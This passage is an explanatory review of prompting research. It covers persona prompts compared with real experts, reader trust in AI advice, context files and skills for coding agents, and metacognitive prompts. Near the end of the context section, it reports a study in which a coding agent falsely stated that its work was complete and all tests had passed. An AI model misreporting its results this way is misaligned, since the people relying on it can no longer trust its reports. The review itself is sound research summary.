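### Whether a role-played expert judges like a real one

Models seem to copy a role's tone more easily than its judgement. Ji and colleagues found that all eight models scored higher for using a role's tone than for reflecting its particular experience and values, although their human raters often disagreed about tone.

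Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared role-played experts with real ones in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. Six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, completed a survey about their use of AI. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, then answered it in the role of each person, given details such as job, industry and size of organisation. Each model did this ten times.

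Most models matched the professionals poorly, with agreement at or near zero on the study's similarity measure across all questions. The professionals often disagreed with one another because their experience and workplaces differed. The models tended towards moderate answers and generic best practice, even when playing people with quite different jobs.

This is weaker evidence about judgement than it first appears. The survey asked how far each person's centre had adopted AI and how its performance had changed, and the model couldn't infer either from a job title. A real analyst from another company would also have had to guess. The prompt also asked the model to answer for a whole group of experts, whereas persona prompts usually ask it to be one expert.

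A second test avoided part of this problem by having the models reproduce only the overall percentages from an earlier survey of 20 practitioners about security alarms. The models got the overall pattern roughly right, but most gave far too much weight to options few practitioners had chosen. In a third test, on annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' answers stayed much the same from year to year while the practitioners' answers changed.

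Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated experts are useful for testing a questionnaire before it goes to people, but cannot replace human respondents. The same caution probably applies when a user asks one model to play three engineers. If the answers in all three roles drift towards standard practice, their agreement is weak evidence that three real engineers would agree.

### Readers who cannot check

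An expert can use a persona answer's added depth and discard its mistakes. Other readers have to rely on things that normally indicate competence, such as a precise figure or a named study, so they would take the invented survey in the incorrect bracket answer as a sign of competence.

The role's name may matter less than one would expect. *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, a 2026 paper, found in an online experiment that readers gave more credence to medical posts by people with a professional title such as "Dr." in their display name. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found no such benefit for an AI system with a professional title. They showed 1,502 US adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, average credibility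 was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was small enough to be due to chance.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. All of the advice was meant to be accurate, but readers found it less credible when it went against common expectations (3.12 versus 3.46). The gap was larger for advice about chest pain than for advice about diet. Readers can doubt correct engineering advice for the same reason. For example, someone who knows that an aluminium alloy is strong may find it hard to believe that a weld makes the part much weaker under repeated loads.

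Readers notice some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people rate 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, five of which were wrong. Readers trusted the wrong replies about two points less on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% called each wrong reply accurate. For chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision, fewer than half rejected the wrong reply. People who felt confident about understanding health information were no more or less trusting. A confident tone also made little difference, because readers thought the tentative replies sounded confident too. The study was exploratory, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided which replies were wrong. Most people know something about heartburn and fevers, so they would probably find errors about metal fatigue harder to spot.

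Experience with a model does not necessarily help people judge whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed hard two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Such immediate feedback is rare in technical work. Someone who follows bad advice about a bracket may find out only when it cracks, perhaps years later.

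None of these experiments gave readers a persona answer and a plain answer to the same question, so the effect of a role prompt on trust remains an inference. It rests on the finding that role prompts add detail and on the difficulty of judging detail from the text alone, which affects trained people too. In *MedFabric* (2026), three annotators with biomedical training saw a medical question, a short piece of retrieved evidence and two answers, one of them fabricated. Together they scored 53.3 at identifying the fabrication, barely better than guessing, probably because the evidence did not include the fact that would have exposed it.

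Asking a second model is not a safe substitute for asking an expert. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how six models weigh claims from competing sources. Jargon from the wrong field barely influenced them. But a source that described a valid method and added impossible statistics gained about 74% as much influence as it did with valid statistics.

A reader who cannot judge the engineering can still compare the answer with the prompt. In the wrong bracket answer, the stress range of 20 MPa comes from the prompt, but the fatigue strength of 95 MPa and the survey of 340 brackets do not. The reader can see from this which claims need a source, but not what is wrong with them.

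## What contextual information adds

Context gives the model new facts about the task, which a role line does not. In experiments from 2026, some effects of context are larger than any reliable effect of a role on accuracy. But some context makes no measurable difference, and some makes the work worse.

### Four kinds of context

The table shows what each kind of context could contribute to the bracket question.

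| Kind | Example | What the model must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the case | The stress range at the weld is 20 MPa. | Guess or ask |
| Definitions and standards | FAT 28 means two million cycles at 28 MPa, and life varies with the inverse cube of the stress range. | Recall the rule, perhaps wrongly |
| Worked examples | Three earlier brackets, each with its weld class, stress range and verdict | Guess how strictly the firm applies the rule |
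| Written procedures | Take the loads from the test record, find the weld class on the drawing, then calculate the life. | Choose its own method |

A model may have learned the fatigue rule from textbooks, but it cannot have learned the load on this particular bracket, which nobody has published. Its training data probably covers famous standards but not a firm's internal ones. Here, "written procedures" means instructions for doing the work, not for checking the finished answer.

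### Why a label cannot supply the stress range

Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits of information. A label that picks one of 1,000 occupations therefore conveys at most about 10 bits, and less if the question already suggests the occupation. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 1,000-word set of instructions can convey several thousand bits.

The label uses ten bits to identify the occupation, which would be enough to state a stress range to the nearest megapascal. A user would write "You are a fatigue engineer" whether the stress range was 10 MPa or 20 MPa. At 10 MPa, the cube rule gives about 44 million cycles and the bracket passes, but at 20 MPa it fails. Even a perfect model could not use the label to tell the two cases apart.

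A short label can still have a large effect, because a few words can lead the model to use a large body of knowledge. But the model must already have learned that knowledge in training.

### A codebook taken apart

Çelebi and Penczynski measured several kinds of context separately in *Much Ado about Prompting* (PLOS One, August 2026). They used three codebooks, which are the instructions researchers give people who sort text into categories.

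All three tasks came from experimental economics. One is to decide whether a chat message between players is a promise or empty talk. The other two are to decide how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows. In the theory behind these two, a level-0 player does not reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

Çelebi and Penczynski divided each codebook into parts and varied them independently:

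- **Classification instructions** define the categories and settle borderline cases. The prompt contained them in full or cut to a single sentence.
- **Experiment context** gives the rules and payoffs of the game. The prompt contained all of it, one of two shortened versions, or none.
- **Theory** explains the levels of reasoning, so only the two strategy codebooks have it. It came in the same four versions.
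- **Worked examples** are messages with their correct labels. The promise codebook had 21, and the strategy codebooks had 13 and 5.

Four models from early 2026 sorted 1,494 statements for the promise task, 493 messages from a voting game and 851 from coordination games. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label two human annotators had agreed on. The table shows the percentage correct for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four. "Full text" means the complete instructions, experiment context and any theory.

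| Prompt | Promises | Strategy: voting game | Strategy: coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instructions | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Full text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| One-line instructions and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

In the voting game, the full text added 33.9 points and the examples added 37.4. Together they added 36.6, when they might have added about 71 if they had contained separate information, so they must contain much the same information. In the coordination games, with only five examples, adding the text to the examples still gained 11.6 points.

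Theory and experiment context each made the other more useful. When the voting-game prompt had only one-line instructions, theory alone helped substantially, but the rules of the game alone helped little or did harm. The rules did help once the theory was included. This makes sense, since a model needs information on both what level 1 means and what a level-1 player would do in this game. Together, theory and rules could partly replace the full instructions. When the prompt already included the full instructions, they added little for the two larger models, and the two smaller models did best with little or no background.

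The full text helped much more with strategy than with promises. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute this to what models learn in training, since ordinary language conveys what a promise is, but training text rarely covers the technical idea of levels of strategic reasoning. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation their analysis could explain on promises, while the classification instructions accounted for 58% in the voting game.

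That explanation is probably right about the definitions, but the model still had something to learn in the promise task. Examples raised accuracy there by 16.6 points, while the full text raised it by only 1.0. GPT-5.4 may have known what a promise is without knowing which borderline cases these annotators counted as promises. The two annotators also found such cases hard to judge, scoring only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) before they resolved their disagreements.

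When the prompt included the full text, a role line alone made no significant difference for any of the four models, but a sentence naming the type of game helped GPT-5.4 by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points in the coordination games. Extra reasoning did not reliably replace the text. With one-line instructions, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 19.7 points in the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points in the voting game. It made no significant difference with the full text.

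This setting was favourable for context because the codebooks were unusually precise, the messages came from games with fixed rules, and the test excluded every message on which the annotators disagreed. A vaguer codebook might help less.

### Rules that exist only in an expert's head

Much expert judgement is not written down in a codebook. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, propose interviewing the expert and putting the resulting decision rule in the prompt. Their simplest example of missing context is a person who asks what colour to paint a living room. A model that lacks information about the light, the furniture and the person's taste can only invent a recommendation or give a generic answer.

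Their method has four steps:

1. The expert lists the factors that matter, with a language model suggesting ones the expert might forget.
2. The model groups the factors under broader questions, and the expert corrects the grouping.
3. The expert judges combinations of answers to the broad questions, for example as acceptable or unacceptable.
4. The expert does the same for the detailed factors under each broad question.

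Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations, far too many to ask an expert about. The method therefore assumes that improving one factor never makes the decision worse, a property called monotonicity. Suppose a team is deciding whether to apply for a grant based on three factors: whether it has understood the call, whether it has the resources and whether its idea is innovative. If the expert would apply with only an innovative idea, they would also apply if either or both of the other answers were yes, so one judgement settles four of the eight combinations.

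Many engineering decisions fit this assumption. A lower stress range or a better weld class never shortens the bracket's life. Bolt tightness does not fit it, because a bolt can be too loose or too tight. The expert would have to restate that factor, perhaps as "tightened to specification".

The evidence consists of case studies on grant proposals, cybersecurity and clinical diagnosis, plus a mathematical analysis of what happens when a model guesses the expert's rule incorrectly. The analysis shows that a model can fail completely despite a low overall error rate. Suppose an expert approves a design only if it meets all ten conditions on a list. A model that rejects everything is wrong on one of the 1,024 possible combinations of met and unmet conditions, but it rejects every design the expert would approve.

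This is a useful warning about how to measure errors. But Kovalerchuk and Fegley constructed the wrong guesses themselves, so their analysis shows how bad a mismatch could be, not how often real models produce one. To measure the method's benefit, researchers would need to give a model cases the expert had already judged, with and without the rule. Sarma and colleagues (2026), whom Kovalerchuk and Fegley cite, came closer to such a test. They reportedly found that models diagnosing psychiatric cases from written descriptions gave too many diagnoses, and that experts' decision trees improved the results, mainly by reducing false alarms.

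### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as write text, are a good way to test the effect of context in real work. Many software projects keep a file of conventions and commands for these agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the file, then run the same hidden tests on both results.

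Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested context files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by models lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Model-written files also raised the cost of a task by 23% on average, and developers' files by up to 19%.

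The agents followed the files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the cost. Most model-written files included an overview of the project, but the files did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Agents can explore the folders themselves, so an overview adds little that they could not easily find out.

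In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no clear effect with newer models either. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Khatri's examination of the near misses is more informative. One task required code to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and more facts about the project would probably not have fixed that.

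One project's file did contain a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result is tentative because it comes from only five tasks.

The content of AGENTS.md files may help explain why studies disagree about their effect on time and output. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that these files cut the median time for a task by about 29% and the average output by 20%. A warning about a slow step can save work, while a request for extra tests adds to it.

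The content of the rules may matter less than their writers expect. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that random rules improved a coding agent's performance by 13.8 points, the same gain as from rules chosen by experts. The rules that helped were prohibitions, and the ones that did harm were positive instructions. If random rules work equally well, at least part of the gain cannot come from expert knowledge.

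The best content also depends on the model. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models write instruction files with every combination of five kinds of content. Each model then had to rebuild five very small programs using only the file. Gemma 4 did best with descriptions of the functions, and GPT-5.4 did best with steps for rebuilding the program. Including all five kinds did not reliably produce better code.

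### Written skills

A skill is a folder containing a written procedure for one type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent opens the folder when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

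Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training text. On one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, skills raised the success rate from zero to 81.5%. But the averages probably overstate how much a typical skill helps, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

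Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no average benefit from 98 public software skills. They tested each skill on ten tasks with four combinations of model and agent, and the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm and 92 had no significant effect. Even if none of the 98 had any effect, about five could reach significance by chance.

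The largest effects look real, though, because they went in the same direction in all four combinations. The best skill, for a configuration library called Viper, added 17.7 points. It helped by getting agents to use the library, which they did in all 40 runs with the skill but only 20 without it. In many of the other runs without the skill, they wrote their own code, which was often faulty.

This also suggests why the two averages differ so much. The agents in the study by Han and colleagues already passed three-quarters of the checks, on the kind of work most common in training data. The tasks in *SkillsBench* were harder and more specialised, and people had picked suitable skills for them. The codebook results show a similar pattern, since detailed text helped most where the model had the least prior knowledge.

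A skill can match a task's topic without doing what the task requires. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, looked for alternative skills for 23 of the *SkillsBench* tasks. For a task on cleaning up laboratory data, the skill ranked as most relevant could convert medical units only if someone specified the data's units, but the task required the agent to work those out. The second-ranked skill covered more of the necessary steps.

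Cheng and colleagues then ranked the skills by how many of the required steps each one supported, which raised the success rate of the first choice by 4 to 6 points. Someone choosing documents for a prompt could likewise ask which steps of the work each document supports.

### Text written by people and by models

Text written by people worked better than text written by models in the most direct comparisons. This was true of developers' instruction files, and the difference was larger for skills. Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before starting each task. Their success rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill, while skills selected by people raised the same agents' success rates by 18 to 25 points.

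Some of the loss was unrelated to how well the agents wrote their skills. Sometimes they never opened them, or writing them took effort that the agents needed for the task. In other cases, the skills contained mistakes stated confidently.

Like bare labels, instructions that a model writes for itself without a new source can only rearrange information the model already has. A developer knows things that neither the model nor the code contains, such as why the team avoids a certain library.

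Model-written text can do better if it draws on new evidence. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that improves its rules using feedback from actual attempts, which provides information the model did not have when it wrote the first version. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5 mini had a success rate of 46% with these rules, compared with 31% with rules written by people, and used nearly 40% fewer tokens.

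### How context fails

Wrong context can be worse than none. If the user copies the weld class as FAT 56 instead of FAT 28, the cube rule multiplies the bracket's calculated life by eight, to about 44 million cycles. The model can do the arithmetic correctly and still approve a bracket that should fail. If the user had given no weld class, the model might have asked for one.

Irrelevant context affects strong models less. Çelebi and Penczynski added unrelated text to their codebooks, and it had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. It did affect the smaller models when the prompt had no examples, but adding examples mostly removed the effect. Agents face a harder version of the problem because they have to choose what to read. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to find the useful skills among many others.

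Accurate context can also cause errors when it is too specific. One skill tested by Han and colleagues contained a template for automated workflows with a standard place to save the files, but the task named a different folder. The agent used the task's folder and passed all 16 checks without the skill, but used the template's location and failed 14 of them with it. Templates therefore need a note on which details the user should replace.

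A recommended method may also be too hard for the model to carry out. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a skill for scheduling exams recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding technique. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three attempts without the skill and ran out of time in all three with it. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skill, once by switching to a simpler method. On 37% of the study's 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and software and hurt others.

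Length alone has a less consistent effect. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models can overlook material in the middle of a long prompt and do worse as inputs grow. In *SkillsBench*, compact and standard-length skills added 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive added only 0.7. But different tasks came with different skills, so the longer documents may have added less because their tasks were harder.

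*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a controlled test of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6. One instruction in the configuration file told the agent to start every function with a certain comment. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to how often the agent obeyed, but the odds of including the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. Even 500 lines is short compared with the documents in which models tend to lose information.

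Agents also follow some kinds of written procedure less often than others. *ZORO* (2026) found that in ordinary use, agents followed 59% of rules about how code should look but only 35% of rules about what to do while writing it, such as asking before deleting something. A system that enforced the rules raised these figures to 75% and 87%. Having software enforce important steps may therefore be safer than relying on the prompt.

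The evidence on conflicting instructions is mixed. McMillan added a second file with an instruction not to put such comments inside functions, but this had no detectable effect on whether the agent included them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a far more damaging conflict. Its rules file required four agents to do exactly what the task specified, but also to add idempotency keys (identifiers that stop a system from carrying out the same request twice), which the tasks had not specified.

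Three of the agents followed the task, and their combined results barely changed. The fourth, Codex, passed 67.7% of the hidden tests, down from 99.0%. Those tests were based on one reading of an ambiguous rule, so some of the failures came from Codex reading it differently. But in 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests had passed, when it had passed fewer than half of the hidden ones. Its own tests did pass, presumably because they were based on its reading of the rules.

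## Prompts that make a model plan and check its work

A metacognitive prompt tells the model to plan and check its work. It adds no character or new facts, so any improvement has to come from better use of what the model already knows and the rest of the prompt. Researchers have reported such improvements since 2023, mostly with models that are old or small by current standards. Almost all of these prompts also make the model write more or make more attempts, which could raise scores even if the planning and checking did nothing.

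### What the prompts borrow from psychology

The psychologist John Flavell set out a model of "cognitive monitoring" in 1979. In his account, people have knowledge about themselves as thinkers, about kinds of task and about strategies. While they work, they also have experiences such as the sense that a problem is harder than it looked. This knowledge and these experiences guide which strategy people choose and whether they check the result.

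In 1987, Ann Brown, who studied how children learn, divided the control of thinking into three activities. A good learner plans before starting, monitors the work while doing it and evaluates the result afterwards. Research on reading from those years found that weaker pupils often had the knowledge they needed to understand a text but did not use it until someone asked them the right questions. Metacognitive prompts rest on the hope that language models also have knowledge they fail to use until prompted.

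In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) define metacognition as a loop of monitoring (judging how the work is going) and control (changing course as a result). They point out that papers on language models often use the word more loosely, for any prompt that makes a model reflect on its output and revise it.

The prompt "Think step by step" includes no instruction to plan or to check the work. If a model starts the calculation for the welded bracket from the strength of unwelded metal, it can do every later step correctly and still approve the bracket, because the prompt doesn't require it to recheck that starting figure. A related prompt called Plan-and-Solve adds instructions to understand the problem, make a plan and carry it out, but none to review the work.

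### Wang and Zhao's five stages

The best-known method comes from Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argued that a chain of thought helps with arithmetic and logic but helps less with understanding what a text means. The table applies the five stages of their prompt to the bracket, with invented answers.

| Stage | Instruction | Possible answer |
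|---|---|---|
| Understand | Clarify the question and the facts given. | The bracket is welded, with weld class FAT 28 and a stress range of 20 MPa. It must last ten million cycles. |
| Judge | Make a preliminary judgement. | It should survive, because this alloy withstands about 95 MPa at ten million cycles. |
| Criticise | Assess that judgement critically. If unsure, reassess it. | That strength applies to unwelded metal. For this weld, the life is 2 million × (28 ÷ 20)³, or about 5.5 million cycles. |
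| Decide | Confirm the final answer and explain it. | No. The calculated life is little more than half the target. |
| Rate confidence | Give a confidence from 0 to 100% and explain it. | 90%, if the weld class and stress range are right. |

The criticism corrects this answer only because the model's training covered the fact that welds weaken aluminium and the prompt gives the weld class. Reflection could not have produced the stress range. The last stage gives the reader a number, which may not be informative.

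All five instructions go into a single prompt, and the model writes all five parts in a single response, so it criticises a judgement it has just written. In one of Wang and Zhao's worked examples, the model must say whether "go" means the same thing for a washing machine that won't go and a day that went well. It first judges that the meanings differ, and in the criticism step it agrees with that judgement.

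### Results in medicine and law

Wang and Zhao tested Llama 2 13B, Google's PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten datasets, with 600 examples from each. Three datasets were biomedical and three were legal. The table shows the four models' average scores when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Step by step | Plan-and-Solve | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general tasks (average) | 85.3 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
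| Finding chemical names in papers | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Classifying drug interactions | 69.4 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| Deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical note | 67.1 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Sorting contract provisions into 100 types | 66.6 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Spotting unfair terms of service | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Labelling EU laws with 100 topics | 29.9 | 31.8 | 35.6 |

The general and clinical-note tasks use accuracy. The others use F1, which rises when a model finds more of the right labels and falls when it adds wrong ones.

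Averaged over all tasks, the five stages beat the step-by-step prompt by a relative 4.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model. Relative gains look larger where scores are low. On EU laws, for example, a relative gain of 15% to 27% is 4.5 to 6.9 points.

On 600 examples, chance typically moves a score near 80% by about 1.6 points, so many of the individual gains are weak evidence. It is more impressive that the five-stage prompt beat both other prompts for every model on every dataset, 40 times out of 40. However, Wang and Zhao (final version June 2024) reported the best result from several rounds of experiments, which favours the five-stage prompt if it was adjusted over more rounds than the others.

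### Overthinking and overcorrection

Wang and Zhao also read the wrong answers and attributed two kinds of error to the method. Overthinking made up 68.3% of these errors, with the model overcomplicating the task and rejecting the plain answer. It was most common on simple tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The other 31.7% were overcorrections, in which the model criticised a correct first judgement and replaced it with a wrong one. These occurred mostly on tasks that depend on fine distinctions, such as the meaning of a word in context.

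A model could overcorrect on the bracket question. Suppose it first correctly answers no, then notes in its criticism that the fatigue rule includes a safety margin. If it changes its answer to yes for that reason, its reflection has introduced a mistake, and the final answer may look more considered than the original.

On the specialist tasks, models made errors specific to the field, such as misreading medical terms and misinterpreting statutes. These errors seem to come from gaps in knowledge, so the same model is unlikely to fix them by checking its answer.

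### The extra-computation objection

A staged answer is longer than an ordinary one, so the model does more computation before it gives its final answer. Perhaps any extra relevant text would help as much as a plan or a criticism.

Methods that make several attempts have a further advantage. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least two of three attempts are right is

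0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A simple vote would then raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4% without any reflection. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. Still, a method that tries three times should at least beat a vote among three plain answers. A fair test of the stages would also need a control prompt that produces equally long answers without any self-examination.

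Wang and Zhao ran half of this test. They put five worked examples in the prompt and compared one staged answer with a vote among ten chains of thought. The staged answer scored higher in 37 of the 40 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. The vote used ten attempts and almost certainly more text than the staged answer, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gain.

The length of the single answer could still explain the staged prompts' better results, because ten short attempts are not the same as one long one. The staged prompts also had richer worked examples, each showing an interpretation, a judgement and a criticism. Their instructions were also specific to the task. For the word-meaning task, the first stage instructs the model to work out what the target word means in both sentences, while "Let's think step by step" includes no such guidance.

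A well-organised prompt can help without extra computation. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared unstructured and structured prompts on several models and tasks. Checklist prompts improved quality the most and used the fewest tokens on average, because they made the expected answer more specific and the models wrote less. But a checklist that specifies the answer is closer to context than to self-examination, so this result does not answer the objection to the metacognitive stages.

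### Questions about causes

Ohtani, Sakurai and Oyama (2024) raised the first doubts about the method in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Metacognitive Prompting in Causal Inference*. They gave models problems about necessary and sufficient causes. An overload is a necessary cause of a cracked bracket if the bracket would not have cracked without it, and a sufficient cause if it would have cracked the bracket whatever else happened.

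Metacognitive prompting, which asked the models to examine their reasoning, was "not necessarily effective" on these problems. Giving the models several solved examples of similar problems, which showed them the right reasoning, worked better, including on problems they could not solve at all with the metacognitive prompt. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that discusses metacognitive prompting for causal questions, concludes that the method needs refinement before models perform genuine metacognitive inference. A simpler explanation is that the models lacked a method for solving these problems, and refining a general instruction to reflect would not supply one.

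A related technique, breaking causal questions into step-by-step instructions, also helped less than expected in *An Exploration of Causal Cognition in Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024). Simpler, more direct questions got better answers.

Splitting a prompt into stages can help a model answer causal questions if the stages spell out the method. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. They turned each step of the PC algorithm, a statistical procedure for this problem, into a question. They then put the questions to the model one at a time, adding the earlier answers to each new prompt. All five models did better than with ordinary prompts, and the results held when the researchers renamed the variables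 or reworded the claims.

This method also uses extra text and several calls to the model, so the same objection applies. But the comparison with Ohtani and colleagues' result suggests that specific steps may help more than a general instruction to reflect. Stages taken from a formal procedure specify what the model should do next, while "critically assess your answer" leaves it to work out what a proper assessment would involve. By the definitions used here, the causal steps count as context because they are a written procedure. An engineer would probably gain more from the prompt "find the weld class, then apply the cube rule" than from "reflect on your answer".

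### Commonsense questions and riddles

Results on commonsense questions have been more favourable. *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting* (2024) had Meta's Llama models work through named operations, such as clarifying the goal, breaking up the task and recognising patterns. It reports significant improvements on school maths problems and a commonsense test. Most of these operations organise the work before there is an answer to check, so the commonsense gains are hard to attribute to self-examination.

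*Improving Commonsense Reasoning and Reliability in LLMs Through Cognitive-Inspired Prompting Frameworks* compared several kinds of prompt on HellaSwag, a test that asks which ending best continues a short description of a scene. Metacognitive prompts gave some of the most reliable gains, but so did prompts that made the model reason through a narrative. The benefit may therefore come from thinking about the scene at greater length rather than from self-monitoring. The two best prompts were metacognitive, but they also included worked examples, so their results can't be attributed to the metacognitive stages alone.

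*MP* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful breakdown, based on riddles. It tests a method for lateral thinking, which means solving a problem by dropping its obvious reading. One riddle asks for the result of the tiny lobster's maths test, and the answer is "Sea-plus".

Their method starts with a strategy for the type of puzzle. For word puzzles, the strategy is to think unconventionally and look for tricks such as double meanings and words that sound alike. The model then identifies the wordplay and chooses an answer. In a final call, it receives its earlier reasoning, reflects on it and answers again. Bai and colleagues added these parts one at a time with GPT-3.5, using four worked examples throughout. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

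| Prompt | Sentence puzzles | Word puzzles | BiRdQA riddles | RiddleSense riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 64.2 | 78.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| With a strategy (average of three) | 70.0 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| With a strategy and the wordplay step | 72.5 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| Full method, with reflection | 73.3 | 88.5 | 80.9 | 81.5 |

On word puzzles, the strategy added 4.5 points, the wordplay step 3.5 and reflection 2.1. The strategy is mostly a hint about how such puzzles work, so it is a form of context. Reflection is the only part in which the model examines its own answer, and it added between 0.8 and 2.9 points across the four tests. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only 120 sentence puzzles and 96 word puzzles. If so, reflection added one correct answer on the sentence puzzles and two on the word puzzles.

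Even these small gains may come from giving the model another try, since Bai and colleagues did not compare reflection with a vote among repeated answers. Their main results also give the step-by-step score on sentence puzzles as 68.3% instead of 64.2%, which would cut the strategy's gain there from 5.8 points to 1.7.

The full method beat the step-by-step prompt on every test and with all five models tried with both, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen1.5 110B. It also sometimes led to a familiar error, in which the model overanalyzed whether each option could make sense and rejected a correct answer it had already given.

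### Rating the difficulty first

Wang and Zhao's prompt checks an answer only after the model has made a first judgement. Flavell's account suggests starting earlier, by sizing up the task. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) turned the theories of Flavell and other psychologists into formal procedures, and Oh, in *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (October 2025), built a working version of Flavell's. It goes through these steps:

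1. **Monitor.** The model lists two or three mathematical ideas that the problem requires and rates its difficulty from 0 to 1, without solving it.
2. **Choose a strategy.** It picks one approach from a list of about 20.
3. **Solve.** It works through the problem using that approach.
4. **Verify.** It scores the solution from 0 to 1 on whether the steps connect, the approach is reasonable, the calculations are correct and the result answers the question.

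If the average score is at least 0.85, the process stops. Otherwise, it starts again and treats the low scores as a reason to rate the problem as harder. After three rounds, the software returns the highest-scoring solution.

The difficulty rating also determines how many tokens the model may use for its solution. The limit is 400 + 400 × difficulty, so a problem rated 0.2 gets 480 tokens and one rated 0.9 gets 760. Harder problems also get a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more varied.

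Using Llama 3.1 8B, Oh tested this on 659 school maths problems from GSM8K. One comparison method, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer. The other, Self-Verification, generates three solutions and tests each by hiding a number in the problem and checking whether the model can recover it from the answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy | Average time | Average attempts |
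|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 442 | 67.1% | 7.5 seconds | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 451 | 68.4% | 7.0 seconds | 2.0 |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 497 | 75.4% | 9.6 seconds | 1.3 |

A gain of seven points on 659 problems is unlikely to be luck, although Oh ran the test only once. Oh thinks monitoring produced the gain by improving first attempts, since about 70% of the problems needed only one round.

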